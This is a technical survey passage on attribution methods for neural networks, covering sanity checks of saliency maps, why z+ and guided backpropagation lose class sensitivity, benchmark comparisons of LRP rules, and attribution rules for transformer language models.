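Nobody knows the correct attributions for a large trained network, so a rule cannot be checked against them as it can on a small circuit. It can still be tested on a weaker requirement, that an explanation should depend on what the network has learned. Several popular backward rules, including z+ and guided backpropagation, did badly on such tests.

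### The randomisation test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a check for attribution maps. They computed the map of a trained classifier for an image, then replaced the learned weights with random values one layer at a time, starting from the last layer, and recomputed the map after each step until no learned weights remained. If the map hardly changes, it cannot explain what the classifier learned.

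The group compared maps by the rank correlation of their pixel scores and by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. In a second test, they trained a copy of the network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. An explanation of the real classifier should look different from an explanation of this copy.

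The maps from the gradient and from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

In maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible even after several blocks of layers in the image classifier Inception v3 were randomized, because both methods multiply by the input. But the signs of the scores became scrambled almost at once, so the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero for signed scores while staying well above zero for absolute values. Many heatmaps discard the signs, so their users would miss this change.

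### Which rules failed, and how badly

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended the test to most modified backward rules then in use. They also found that a bug in the earlier code had kept guided backpropagation maps identical when early layers were randomized. After the bug was fixed, the maps still did not depend on the last layer.

The z+ rule, the αβ rule with constants (2, 1), deconvolutional networks and RectGrad also failed. DeepLIFT was the only modified rule that passed. LRP-0 also passed, but it is the same as gradient × input.

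Two further experiments did not change the trained weights. In the first, Sixt and colleagues explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. The failing rules produced almost the same map for both classes, with an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in VGG-16 were nearly indistinguishable.

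In the second experiment, they replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two different sets of random numbers, passed each set down, and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. Every rule except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99 in some network, although the αβ rule with (5, 4) converged less on VGG-16. For z+, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network.

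Sixt and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the problem partly because standard test images show a single object. A map that highlights that object looks right whichever class it was meant to explain.

### Why z+ loses the class

A small network shows how this happens. Each layer has three units, all with activation 1:

- The first unit adds units 1 and 2 of the layer below and subtracts unit 3.
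- The second adds units 2 and 3 and subtracts unit 1.
- The third adds units 3 and 1 and subtracts unit 2.

There are no biases, so every pre-activation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the same pattern can repeat for any number of layers. The first unit of the top layer stands for "cat" and the second for "dog". The table shows how a relevance of 1 propagates backward from each unit.

| Layers passed | z+, cat | z+, dog | LRP-0, cat | LRP-0, dog |
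|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | −1, 3, −1 | −1, −1, 3 |
| 4 | 0.31, 0.31, 0.38 | 0.38, 0.31, 0.31 | −5, −5, 11 | 11, −5, −5 |
| 6 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 43, −21, −21 | −21, 43, −21 |

The shares of one layer form a matrix, with a column for each unit above and a row for each unit below. Passing relevance through six layers multiplies six such matrices. Under z+, each entry of the product is either 21/64 or 22/64, so its three columns are almost equal. A matrix has rank one when its columns are all multiples of a single column. With such a matrix, the choice of class can change only the overall size or sign of the result, not its proportions.

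Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices generally approach rank one. Each new column mixes the previous columns with non-negative weights, so it lies between them, and the range of directions shrinks with every multiplication. The theorem excludes some cases, such as units that never share an input. It also concerns infinitely long products, so experiments were needed to show that real networks are deep enough. In simulations with layer sizes like those of VGG-16, the columns became equal to within rounding error after about seven multiplications.

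The random-path description of z+ leads to the same conclusion. As a path moves down through layers that mix their inputs, its position depends less on the output unit where it started. This can happen even if every split is sensible. Splitting credit equally between the two inputs of an AND unit may be right at that unit, but a long chain of such splits can still erase the difference between the attributions for different classes.

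A convolutional unit receives inputs only from a small patch, so the mixing is partly local. The choice of class can still make one region of the map brighter than another, but the pattern within each region stays the same.

Gu and colleagues had proposed in 2018 that the cause was instead the on/off states of the ReLUs and the max-pooling selections, which are the same for every class. These cannot be a sufficient cause, because the gradient also depends on them and its map does change with the class.

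### Keeping negative contributions

LRP-0 keeps the two classes distinct in the example because its negative shares prevent the columns from becoming more alike. But it also splits an output of 1 into scores of 43, −21 and −21. Large scores that nearly cancel are one reason why gradient-based maps look noisy.

Negative shares help only if they are large enough. The αβ rule with (2, 1) equals LRP-0 in the example, yet it collapsed in VGG-16 and ResNet-50. A rough calculation suggests why. In a unit with 500 equally active inputs and random weights centred on zero, the positive contributions add up to around ten times the typical pre-activation. In such a unit, LRP-0 behaves like an αβ rule with α near 10, so fixing α at 2 removes most of the cancellation that distinguished the classes. The constants (5, 4) lie in between, which fits their partial convergence on VGG-16. Sixt and colleagues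 found that these constants gave noisier maps.

DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but converts each into the other at negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this conversion, DeepLIFT also converged.

Users had already found ways to make LRP maps more sensitive to the class, for example by using LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, maps made this way changed under randomisation, but mostly in the brightness of whole regions. On ResNet-50, the collapse remained because the network has only one fully connected layer and its late convolutional layers mix information from almost the whole image.

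Another remedy is contrastive LRP. Gu and colleagues developed it after finding that z+ highlighted both animals in a picture of a zebra and an elephant, regardless of which one they asked about. Their method computes one map for "zebra" and another for everything except "zebra", subtracts the second from the first and keeps only the positive differences. This removes what the two maps share, and the remainder falls mostly on the zebra.

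They checked this by covering a small patch around the highest-scoring pixel and measuring how much the score of the correct class fell.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, all other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, negated weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

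The contrast clearly helps on AlexNet, an older and shallower classifier, but only slightly on VGG-16. Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not remove the convergence. The small network supports their objection, since its cat and dog maps differ by only 1/64 at two of the three inputs after six layers. Subtraction can recover this difference, but it cannot restore detail that both maps have lost. Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test but did best on VGG-16, so its maps must contain something useful.

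### Recovering the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. They start with a small, untrained convolutional network with random weights.

Consider one image patch y, scaled to length 1, and many filters w whose entries come from a normal distribution with standard deviation c. A filter responds if w·y is positive. Among the filters that respond, the component along y is always positive, while every component at right angles to y is as often positive as negative and averages out. Counting the silent filters as zero, the average is

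c·y/√(2π)

which is the patch itself, apart from its scale. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded and keeps only those with positive weights to the output, so they all count with the same sign and their sum resembles the patch. The gradient also includes filters with negative weights. The two groups cancel, and noise remains.

The experiments supported this account. With 256 random filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture of a tabby cat, while the gradient produced noise. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters, even on a smaller image, because averaging converges much faster on small patches. Deconvolutional networks recovered the cat only after Nie and colleagues added max-pooling, which passes signals back mainly to units that responded.

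In a trained VGG-16, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image, because the learned filters do not respond to some patches, such as those without edges. Randomising the fully connected layers had almost no effect on the map, while randomising convolutional layers changed it. Nie and colleagues also altered a picture of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. So guided backpropagation reflects what the convolutional layers have learned to detect, and very little of how the network uses those features to choose a class.

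*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets the same behaviour more favourably. It describes the modified rules, including z+, as versions of a "negative filtering rule" and takes their maps to show the input information the network used. This would explain why covering the highlighted pixels lowers the output even though the maps barely change when the weights are randomised.

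For a photograph of a single object, the information the network used and the information that supports the predicted class are mostly the same. They differ when the picture contains a zebra and an elephant, and the maps show both animals. The theory also ignores biases, because the rules it covers do not use them. An AND unit depends on its bias to require both features at once, so these maps may show that the network used two features without showing that it needed them together.

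### Objections to the test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) evaluated attribution methods by replacing the highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies and measuring how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. Several of LRP's developers were in the group, but the group's objections to the test can be checked independently of LRP.

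One objection concerns the similarity measure. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that returned random noise for every image would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, so part of their success in the test may come from noise alone.

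The other objection is that randomising the upper layers does not change everything a good explanation should show. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake in an image, no upper layer can make it relevant. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a unit has equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, with the strong ones at least ten times larger, and its weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues proved that if the strong inputs make a positive total contribution, the weak ones have only about a 3 percent chance of contributing at least as much.

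Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve still more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map also barely changed, which was appropriate given how similar the network's output remained.

Other work found that whether a method passes depends on the test setup. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and compared networks trained for different labels. Guided backpropagation passed this version, as did the gradient. This result is compatible with guided backpropagation recovering the image, since networks trained for different tasks can learn different filters. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found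 that results vary with the randomisation technique, but that DeepLIFT and the methods with unmodified gradients were again sensitive to the weights.

Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a network's parameters should change its explanation. They recommend using the test to detect whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. This good advice undermines any ranking of rules by SSIM alone.

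The objections are a much weaker defense of z+ against the charge of class insensitivity. Explaining two classes of the same trained network involves no random weights, and the cosine test does not use SSIM. Shared lower features can explain some similarity between two classes' maps, but not why random relevance from above ends up in nearly the same proportions every time. Rules that keep large negative contributions, at least in the upper layers, avoid part of this problem, so evidence against using z+ in every layer does not apply to every version of LRP.

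### Paths that change under a map that does not

*Playing the Network Backward* moves the test from the map to the routes that relevance takes. Its games give each network a probability distribution over backward paths, and the map records only where those paths end. If A(p) and B(p) are the probabilities of path p in two networks, the Hellinger distance between the distributions is

H = √(1 − Σₚ √(A(p)·B(p)))

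H is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no path in common. The paths move one layer at a time, so a single backward pass can compute H exactly.

H rose as soon as the researchers randomised the first layer, and it levelled off near the distance between fully random models as they randomised more. That distance is slightly below 1 because some paths stop early at inactive units, and these short paths can coincide. Among paths that reach the input, the distance is almost exactly 1.

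By contrast, some maps still correlated with the originals after full randomisation. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the game that reproduces the αβ rule with (2, 1) had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map, the highest of all the methods tested. On VGG-16, the ε rule kept a correlation of 0.341. For individual images, map similarity was a poor predictor of path similarity.

This answers the objection that the rules' backward calculation ignores the learned weights. The weights do change the routes, but that information is lost when the map adds up all the paths that end at the same input. The three-unit network is an extreme case. Under z+, its cat and dog paths start at different units, so they share no path and H is 1, yet the two maps are almost equal after six layers.

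This does not improve the maps themselves, and *Playing the Network Backward* says that they still fail. Anyone who looks at a heatmap or prunes a network by its input scores is still using the part that changed too little.

A large distance is also easy to obtain in a deep network. If two networks differ only moderately at each step, so that the sum in the formula would be 0.9 for one layer, the sum falls to 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19 over sixteen layers and H reaches 0.90. The distance shows that the routes differ, but not that they follow the evidence for a class. Early evidence suggests that the routes do contain some information about the class. For every architecture tested, at least one of the two games gave different distances for same-class and different-class image pairs. To use this information, an explanation would have to keep at least some of the hidden units along each path instead of reducing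 everything to one number per pixel.

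## Which split rules do best on image classifiers, and by which measure?

No split rule does best on every measure. In a 2026 comparison, the rule whose relevance was most concentrated on the labelled object did worse than simpler LRP rules when the researchers erased the highest-scored pixels. It was also less stable under small changes to the image. How much each result matters depends on how the measure works.

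### Localisation, faithfulness and stability

Localisation tests whether relevance falls on the labelled object. *Playing the Network Backward* uses masks that mark every pixel of the object, and computes the share of the map inside the mask:

localisation = Σ |Rᵢ| over pixels in the object / Σ |Rᵢ| over all pixels

A random map scores roughly the fraction of the image that the object fills. Zimmermann and Loho measured this at 0.425 on 566 photographs, so a score of 0.5 is only slightly better than chance.

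Pixel flipping tests faithfulness by removing the highest-scored pixels first. In the 2026 comparison, the image's average colour replaces the removed pixels, and the measure is the average class score over the removal of the first 20 percent of pixels. Lower is better, because a faithful map should give its highest scores to the pixels that the class score depends on.

Maximum sensitivity measures stability. It is the largest relative change in the map across 50 trials, each of which adds small random noise to the image. Lower is better here too, but a method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect score of zero.

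Agreement with an object mask doesn't measure faithfulness, because a network may use something other than the object. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and gets a poor localisation score. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) likewise argues that a map outlining a bird is incorrect if the network relies on the background.

Localisation and pixel flipping can disagree. Zimmermann and Loho measure pixel flipping by how much the class score drops, so higher is better. On VGG-16, a map that copied the object mask had perfect localisation but scored 1.054 on pixel flipping, below both Grad-CAM++, a popular heatmap method (1.245), and a random map (1.585). This is probably because scattered grey pixels disturb the whole image, while erasing a compact patch leaves the rest intact. Pixel flipping therefore partly measures how a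 network reacts to damage that was absent from its training images.

### Which errors pixel flipping can detect

The order of removal determines whether the test can detect missing credit. Suppose inputs a, b, c and d are all on, but only a and b affect the output. One map gives equal credit to a and b, and another gives all the credit to a. The table lists the output before any removal and after each of the four, averaged over the possible orders of tied inputs.

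| Function | Credited inputs | Highest scores removed first | Lowest scores removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| a AND b | a and b | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| a AND b | a only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0, 0 |
| a OR b | a and b | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| a OR b | a only | 1, 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |

The usual test removes the inputs with the highest scores first. In an AND, the first removal breaks the condition whether or not the map credited the other input, so the test can't detect a rule that gives one of the two inputs nothing, as Rescale does for min(3, 2). Removing the lowest scores first detects this, but it can't detect a rule that gives nothing to one of the alternatives in an OR.

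In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) remove the inputs with the lowest scores first, to avoid penalising a map that credits only one of several redundant inputs when that input is enough. *Playing the Network Backward* removes the inputs with the highest scores first, as do Zimmermann and Loho, so their faithfulness results are weak evidence about which inputs are required together.

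### Tests with known answers

With synthetic images, researchers can know in advance what a network should use. In the CLEVR-XAI benchmark, by Arras, Osman and Samek, a network answers questions about computer-rendered scenes of simple objects, and masks show which objects matter for the answer. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles on crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Some shapes are very small, which exposes methods that produce only coarse maps.

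*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses 64×64 images from the XAI-TRIS benchmark, which contain block shapes on a noisy background. In the XOR version, every image contains two shapes and the class depends on how their signs combine, so neither shape is enough by itself to determine the class. The benchmark also tests whether methods wrongly credit suppressor variables, which are inputs that carry no information about the class but help a network cancel noise in other inputs.

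A trained network may not use its data as intended, even when we know how the data was made, so Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of their test networks by hand in *XAI-Units*. Their tests cover AND, OR, features that cancel and inputs for which a value of zero matters. For AND and OR, they measure the squared difference between a method's scores and the expected ones. The tests also revealed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an attribution method.

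Even when we know exactly how a model computes its output, the correct attribution scores depend on what they are meant to measure. For example, when both inputs to an AND are 1, each input should score ½ if the scores are meant to add up to the output, but 1 if each score is meant to predict the effect of removing that input. The expected scores in a test therefore depend on which of these its designer chose to measure.

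Schwenke and Atzmueller train networks on data labelled by AND, OR and XOR gates, with added inputs that have no effect on the label. They check whether the relevant inputs score higher than the irrelevant ones, without fixing exact scores. Every method they analysed missed necessary information in some scenarios, and many gave positive scores to irrelevant inputs. Scores for pairs of inputs helped distinguish the gates, which fits the earlier result that AND and OR can produce identical scores for single inputs.

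### The 2026 comparison

*Playing the Network Backward* compares attribution methods on three ImageNet classifiers: the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The researchers tried 2,021 configurations on 50 validation images. For each method, they kept the settings with the best localisation and, separately, those with the best faithfulness, and then evaluated both on 565 test images. On ViT-B/16 with the localisation settings, a different method did best on each measure.

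| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.458 | 7.93 | 1.090 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 7.50 | 0.897 |
| γ rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| αβ with (2, 1) | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| αβ with (2, 1), sharpened | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

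The sharpened rule uses a temperature of 0.4, so large contributions get more than their proportional share. It also gives less weight to image patches whose attention scores would vary most under noise. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by removing many combinations of image regions, took 6.71 seconds per image, compared with 0.10 seconds for AttnLRP.

The sharpened rule also led in localisation on Pascal VOC, another set of photographs. It scored 0.459 with unchanged settings, while the best competing method scored 0.413, even though the researchers had tuned the competitors' settings, where they had any, on the new photographs. AttnLRP again did best on pixel flipping, with 2.31 against 3.06.

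Small details of a measure can also change the ranking. The pointing game, another localisation test, counts a hit if the highest-scored pixel lies on the object. KernelSHAP had the highest score, 0.961, but it gives every pixel in a region the same value. Around a thousand pixels typically tied for first place, and the test counted a hit if any of them lay on the object. When the researchers averaged every map over 16×16 blocks, KernelSHAP fell to 0.903, below the γ rule's 0.968.

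On the convolutional networks, the LRP rules again had better localisation than the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

| Method | VGG-16: localisation | Pixel flipping | Sensitivity | ResNet-50: localisation | Pixel flipping | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.522 | 10.96 | 1.212 | 0.481 | 5.91 | 1.448 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.550 | 11.89 | 1.132 | 0.510 | 5.83 | 1.203 |
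| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0.542 | 9.32 | 1.193 | 0.543 | 5.29 | 1.273 |
| ε rule | 0.613 | 8.61 | 1.173 | 0.603 | 5.14 | 1.246 |
| γ rule, composite | 0.601 | 10.07 | 0.515 | 0.711 | 4.53 | 0.633 |
| αβ with (2, 1) | 0.619 | 9.49 | 0.551 | 0.693 | 4.71 | 0.708 |
| αβ with (2, 1), sharpened | 0.685 | 9.64 | 1.349 | 0.719 | 4.70 | 0.798 |

The sharpened rule localises best on both networks, but only narrowly on ResNet-50. The most stable method on VGG-16 is a modified gradient that avoids units likely to vary under noise (0.278). The most stable method on ResNet-50 is LayerCAM, which produces coarse maps from a late layer (0.274).

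The αβ rule localised well, but its maps for different classes were almost identical on these two networks (see the previous section). Photographs with one main object cannot reveal this fault. The comparison tested DeepLIFT only with Rescale, so it provides no evidence about RevealCancel.

### What sharpening does

At a temperature of 0.3, contributions of 3 and 2 get 79 and 21 percent of the relevance, whereas a proportional split would give them 60 and 40. The researchers varied only the temperature, around the settings chosen for localisation.

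| Temperature | ViT-B/16: localisation | Pixel flipping | VGG-16: localisation | Pixel flipping | ResNet-50: localisation | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.723 | 7.64 | 0.685 | 9.64 | 0.733 | 5.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 7.31 | 0.626 | 9.14 | 0.709 | 4.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.556 | 6.97 | 0.643 | 8.98 | 0.716 | 4.80 |
| 1 | 0.461 | 7.42 | 0.618 | 9.25 | 0.713 | 4.70 |

On all three networks, the lowest temperature gave the best localisation and the worst pixel-flipping scores. Higher temperatures spread relevance to the object's surroundings, some of which the network may use.

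Sharpening is also risky when an AND-like unit needs two inputs together. If one input contributes more, a low temperature moves credit towards it. The shares multiply from layer to layer, so the smaller input can lose nearly all its credit even though the unit would be off without it. Mask agreement and the usual pixel flipping would not reliably detect this.

### Letting inactive units contribute

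Two recent approaches recover information that an inactive ReLU normally blocks. Zimmermann and Loho do so by splitting the network into two monotone parts. SplitLRP applies LRP to the split network, and SplitGrad uses its modified gradients. Their results on VGG-16 depend heavily on which layer the map is taken from. In this table, higher pixel-flipping scores are better.

| Method | Layer | Localisation | Pixel flipping | Sensitivity |
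|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ rule | Input | 0.615 | 1.918 | 0.519 |
| SplitGrad | 12 | 0.635 | 1.756 | 0.651 |
| SplitGrad | 14 | 0.540 | 2.186 | 0.857 |
| SplitLRP | 26 | 0.588 | 1.473 | 0.282 |
| Random map | – | 0.425 | 1.585 | – |

SplitLRP is the most stable method here, but it does worse than a random map on pixel flipping. This was also true on ResNet-18, where SplitLRP scored 0.697 and the random map scored 1.067. Zimmermann and Loho call SplitLRP competitive in faithfulness, but these figures do not support that claim. SplitGrad is more promising, though no single layer gave it both good localisation and good pixel-flipping scores.

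Stability needs to be read together with other measures, because lowering SplitGrad's setting, α, too far makes its maps more stable but worse at localising. At α = 0.5, where SplitGrad uses a multiple of the original gradient, sensitivity was 0.616 and localisation at layer 26 was 0.543. Lowering α to 0.35 reduced sensitivity to 0.238 and raised localisation to 0.617. At α = 0, sensitivity fell to 0.028, but localisation was 0.449, close to that of a random map.

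Semantic Pullbacks, the method in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025), changes the backward pass more directly. It replaces the gradient's on/off switch at each ReLU with a gradual one and also softens the choice of winner in max-pooling. These changes apply only to the backward pass, so the network's predictions stay the same.

A soft switch can follow the cumulative curve of a normal distribution. In OR circuit A with both inputs on, the hidden unit has a pre-activation of −1, and a curve with a width of 0.6 lets through about 5 percent of the signal. Each input gets a sensitivity of about 0.05, whereas the ordinary gradient gives 0. The soft switch approximates an average over nearby images, which makes sense because a slightly different image might have switched the unit on.

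Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the gradient in four explanation procedures and evaluated each on three networks with five measures, for a total of 60 comparisons. Results improved in 46, got worse in seven and were inconclusive in seven. On the two convolutional networks, they improved in 33 of 40.

On ResNet-50, replacing the plain gradient with the soft version reduced maximum sensitivity from 0.952 to 0.119 and infidelity from 83.3 to 6.0. Infidelity is the squared difference between the output change that a map predicts for a perturbation and the actual change. On mosaics of several photographs, a measure of how much relevance fell on the target class rose from 0.634 to 0.746.

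The gains were smaller and less consistent on measures that correlate pixel scores with changes in the output. The comparison also included integrated gradients and DeepLIFT but no LRP rule, so it shows that soft switches improve on the gradient but not whether they improve on the γ rule, which also makes the gradient less erratic.

### Stability and negative activations

Gibaru and Nyiri measured how noise affects the rules they derived from an optimisation problem. On VGG-16, noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5 percent and the maps from their other rules by 0.06 to 0.11 percent. This agrees with their proof that LRP-0 can jump when a ReLU switches on.

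The rules were also tested on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network whose hidden units can have negative values. There, LRP-0 no longer equals gradient × input, and z+ loses part of the output, probably because a unit with a negative value may have no positive contributions to receive its relevance.

The most faithful of their rules on ConvNeXt-Tiny was an αβ rule that weights positive contributions by the unit's value divided by the largest value in its layer. Negative contributions get the remaining weight, so a unit at half the maximum sends half its relevance to each group. Their measure, the area between perturbation curves, compares removing the lowest scores first with removing the highest scores first, so it can detect both missing requirements and missing alternatives, at least in simple cases like the four-input example.

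### Composite rules

Many of the best LRP results come from composite rules, which apply different rules in different layers. A common composite for convolutional networks uses zB at the input, γ in the convolutional layers and ε in the fully connected layers.

The rules suit different layers. The zB rule can assign credit to a pixel whose value is zero, the γ rule limits the size of the shares where contributions nearly cancel, and the ε rule keeps the negative contributions that help distinguish classes.

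On ResNet-50, *Playing the Network Backward* compared 15 settings of this composite with 15 that used γ in every layer. The settings selected for localisation and for faithfulness were both composites. The one selected for faithfulness had the best pixel-flipping score of any method on that network, 4.43. AttnLRP, which had the best pixel-flipping score on ViT-B/16, is also a composite, with separate settings for convolutional, linear and attention layers.

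VGG-16 is a counterexample. Selecting for localisation gave a composite, and selecting for faithfulness gave γ in every layer. On the test images, the uniform γ rule did better than the composite on pixel flipping (7.89 against 10.07) and even on localisation (0.615 against 0.601). The composite was more stable, with a sensitivity of 0.515 against 0.702.

Composites also greatly increase the number of choices. Four candidate rules and three groups of layers give 64 combinations, not counting the choice of ε or γ. The arguments for each rule usually concern a single unit, so they don't determine at which layer to switch from one rule to the next.

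### Tuning a rule to the measure

There are so many split rules that researchers usually choose one by testing, and the measure they use affects which rule does best. On ViT-B/16, the 2026 comparison covered 672 settings of the αβ family, 15 of the γ rule and 11 of AttnLRP. The αβ family also has a temperature setting that directly controls how concentrated the map is, which gives it an advantage when the measure is how much relevance falls inside a mask.

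Selecting for faithfulness reverses the ranking. AttnLRP then does better on both measures, scoring 0.629 on localisation and 6.12 on pixel flipping (where lower is better), compared with 0.549 and 6.78 for the αβ family. The researchers report both selections for every method.

The sharpened rule's lead on VGG-16 also depends on which version of the ε rule it is compared with. It leads by 0.072 over the version used for localisation (ε = 0.5), which scored 0.613, and by 0.046 over the version selected for faithfulness (ε = 1), which scored 0.639.

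Separate test images protect against settings that happen to suit the validation images, but not against a poorly chosen measure. For the classifier that recognises boats by the water, tuning for mask agreement would favour whichever setting moved relevance from the water to the boat, and the resulting map would hide the flaw that an engineer might be using it to find.

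## How are split rules used to trace influence inside language models?

A ReLU network multiplies activations only by fixed weights. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, also multiplies activations by each other in its gated layers and in its attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text. Its normalisation steps divide activations by their overall size. Split rules for sums don't cover these operations, so researchers have added rules that do. They mostly use these rules to find which parts of a model produce a given behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

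### Why the gradient counts a product twice

For inputs of 0 or 1, the product x₁x₂ computes AND, and gradient × input double-counts it as it does the AND unit. The derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor, so each factor gets credit for the whole product. The AND unit's bias offsets the excess, but a product has no bias, so relevance is not conserved.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from attention, where a query multiplies a key and both depend on the same activation X. If X is 3 and the query and key weights are 4 and 5, the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Setting X to zero lowers the product by 180, but gradient × input gives 3·(4·15 + 5·12) = 360.

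The half rule passes half of the gradient to each factor, so each factor of a satisfied AND gets ½, its Shapley value for a zero reference. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this rule conserves relevance in a gated layer if the backward pass treats the layer's activation function as a fixed multiplier. Under that condition, doubling the layer's input quadruples its output. For any function with this property, gradient × input adds up to twice the output, so halving the gradient makes the total equal the output.

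Halving gives the right total for a change to zero, but not for smaller changes. In the example, the product equals 20X².

| X changes from 3 to | True change | Gradient estimate | Half rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −180 | −360 | −180 |
| 2 | −100 | −120 | −60 |

Halving is also wrong for a component that affects the query but not the key, since the product is then linear in that component and the full gradient is correct. Edin and colleagues call their use of the rule an oversimplification, but it helped in their tests. They removed the highest-scoring words from a set of yes/no questions and measured the effect on the prediction of Gemma-2 2B, a small language model. The effect was 0.59 with their full method and 0.09 without the halving.

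### Holding the other nonlinearities fixed

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) collects the usual rules for transformers. All the new rules except the half rule hold some quantity constant during the backward pass.

| Operation | Held constant | Who gets the relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Attention weights | The values that the head copies |
| Normalisation | The divisor | The activation being divided |
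| Smooth activation function | Output divided by input | The unit's input, in full |
| Product of two activations | Nothing, but the gradient is halved | Both factors equally |

A common form of normalisation divides each activation by the root mean square of all of them. For activations of 1 and 7, the divisor is 5, so the 7 becomes 1.4. For this output, gradient × input gives scores of 0.028 to the 7 and −0.028 to the 1. The scores cancel because doubling both activations leaves the output unchanged. Treating the divisor as a constant 5 instead gives 1.4 to the 7 and 0 to the 1. The 7's score then matches the effect of setting it to zero, which lowers the output from 1.4 to 0.

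Many language models replace the ReLU with the smooth function SiLU, which outputs z·σ(z), where σ(z) rises gradually from 0 to 1. The split rule for SiLU treats σ(z) as a fixed gain, which is the same as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a reference of zero. At z = −1, SiLU outputs −0.27 and the rule assigns all of it to z, whereas gradient × input assigns −0.07. For a ReLU, the gain is 1 or 0, so the rule is the same as the ordinary gradient.

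When its attention weights are frozen, an attention head computes a weighted sum of values. The queries and keys that determine those weights then receive no attribution, even if the model's answer depends on the head attending to the right word. Edin and colleagues therefore also propagate attribution through the weights, but they show that the ordinary gradient along this path is often close to zero. The softmax function turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose two positions have weights close to 0.5 and both hold the value 1, while a third has almost no weight and holds 0. Lowering the first position's score shifts its weight to the second, so the output stays near 1. The gradient with respect to each score is therefore close to zero, as it is for two inputs that both satisfy an OR.

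The researchers found cases like this in every text they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 per text depending on the model and dataset. Their method, GIM, combines halving and frozen normalisation with a flatter softmax in the backward pass. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, doubling the softmax temperature raises the third weight from 0.3 to 3.9 percent. Lowering one of the high scores then also moves some weight to the position with score 0, so the gradient no longer vanishes. This approximates the effect of lowering both high scores together, which is the wrong quantity if an upstream change would affect only one of them.

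### Activation patching, attribution patching and RelP

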